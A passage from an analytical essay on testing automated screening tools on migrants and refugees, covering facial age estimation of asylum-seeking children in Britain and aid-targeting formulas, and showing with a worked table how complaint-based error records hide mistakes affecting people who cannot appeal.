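The British plan partly fits this description. Shops and websites used facial age estimation first, but The Independent found no known case of its use in migration, where mistakes do far more harm. Migrants have also literally been test subjects, because most of the Home Office's test images came from the records of visa and residence permit applicants. The department said it had followed legal advice and had not shared the images externally.

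Keeping photographs of children seeking asylum out of these tests protects their privacy but makes errors on their faces harder to find. The 63 organisations identify this conflict in their letter. They argue that nobody could lawfully have obtained consent to train the software on such photographs, and that without them it could not judge these children's faces accurately. They conclude that using the technology on these children could never be lawful, which goes too far because consent is not the only legal basis for processing personal data. Careful tests on stored photographs, with strict limits on access, are much less dangerous than trying the software for the first time on children at Dover.

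One argument from supporters of screening tools is that people also make bad decisions. Biometric Update notes that British officials misjudged hundreds of children in 2025 without using software. These errors are a good reason to look for a better method, but they do not show that officers would decide better with facial age estimation.

Scarcity is a stronger defence of the formulas for food and cash. An agency with money for only half of the poor families has to choose among them, and a formula may miss fewer of them than a lottery or a local official picking favourites would. This justifies using some method of selection, but not one with unknown error rates. WFP's randomised trial in Lebanon was more openly an experiment on poor households than Kenya's ration categories were, but it is easier to defend because researchers compared the methods, measured the harm and published the results.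 A new tool is objectionable more because the people in charge learn so little from it than because it is an experiment.

The testing-ground argument is weakest where a tool gives people care they would otherwise go without, as the chest X-ray software in Kakuma can. The refugees there still deserve to know how often it is wrong, but refusing the software on their behalf could leave more of them ill.

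### How missing complaints hide errors

Agencies often learn about mistakes from complaints and appeals, so they learn least about mistakes that affect people who cannot complain. Suppose an age estimation tool screens 1,000 people under 18 at each of two reception centres, one in a city with a free law clinic and the other on a remote island, and makes the same number of mistakes at both. The agency would probably learn about fewer of the mistakes on the island, where it is harder to complain.

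| | City centre | Island centre |
|---|---|---|
| Children screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly classed as adults | 200 | 200 |
| Challenge the result | 150 | 10 |
| Win | 120 | 8 |
| Recorded error rate | 12% | 0.8% |
| Errors that stay hidden | 80 | 192 |

The true error rate is 20% at both centres, but the records make the tool look 15 times more accurate on the island. Appeals succeed 80% of the time in both places, so their success rate would not reveal the problem. A manager who trusted the records might send the city's staff to the island to learn how to avoid mistakes.

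The records could also distort later versions of the tool. If the developer retrained it on the corrected cases, 120 of the 128 examples would come from the city. If the two centres held people from different countries, the new version might improve mainly for those who already had lawyers.

Complaints are also an unreliable measure of mistakes in the person's favour. Neither an adult whom officers treat as a child nor a family that gets too much food has much reason to report the mistake, so both critics and ministers can misread the complaint figures.

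Some people are left out of the data before they could complain. Janmyr and Mourad point out that UNHCR's annual vulnerability survey in Lebanon took its sample from registered refugees, although the government had stopped new registrations in 2015 and only about two-thirds of the country's Syrian refugees were registered. An unregistered family could be destitute without being recorded as poor in the survey or counted later as wrongly excluded.

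The remedy is to check a random sample of results, whether or not anyone has complained. If social workers fully assessed 100 randomly chosen young people at each centre, they would find about 20 mistakes at each, give or take eight. The sample would have to include people whom the tool had treated favourably. Such checks cost money, and the agency that would pay for them is usually the one whose mistakes they would expose.
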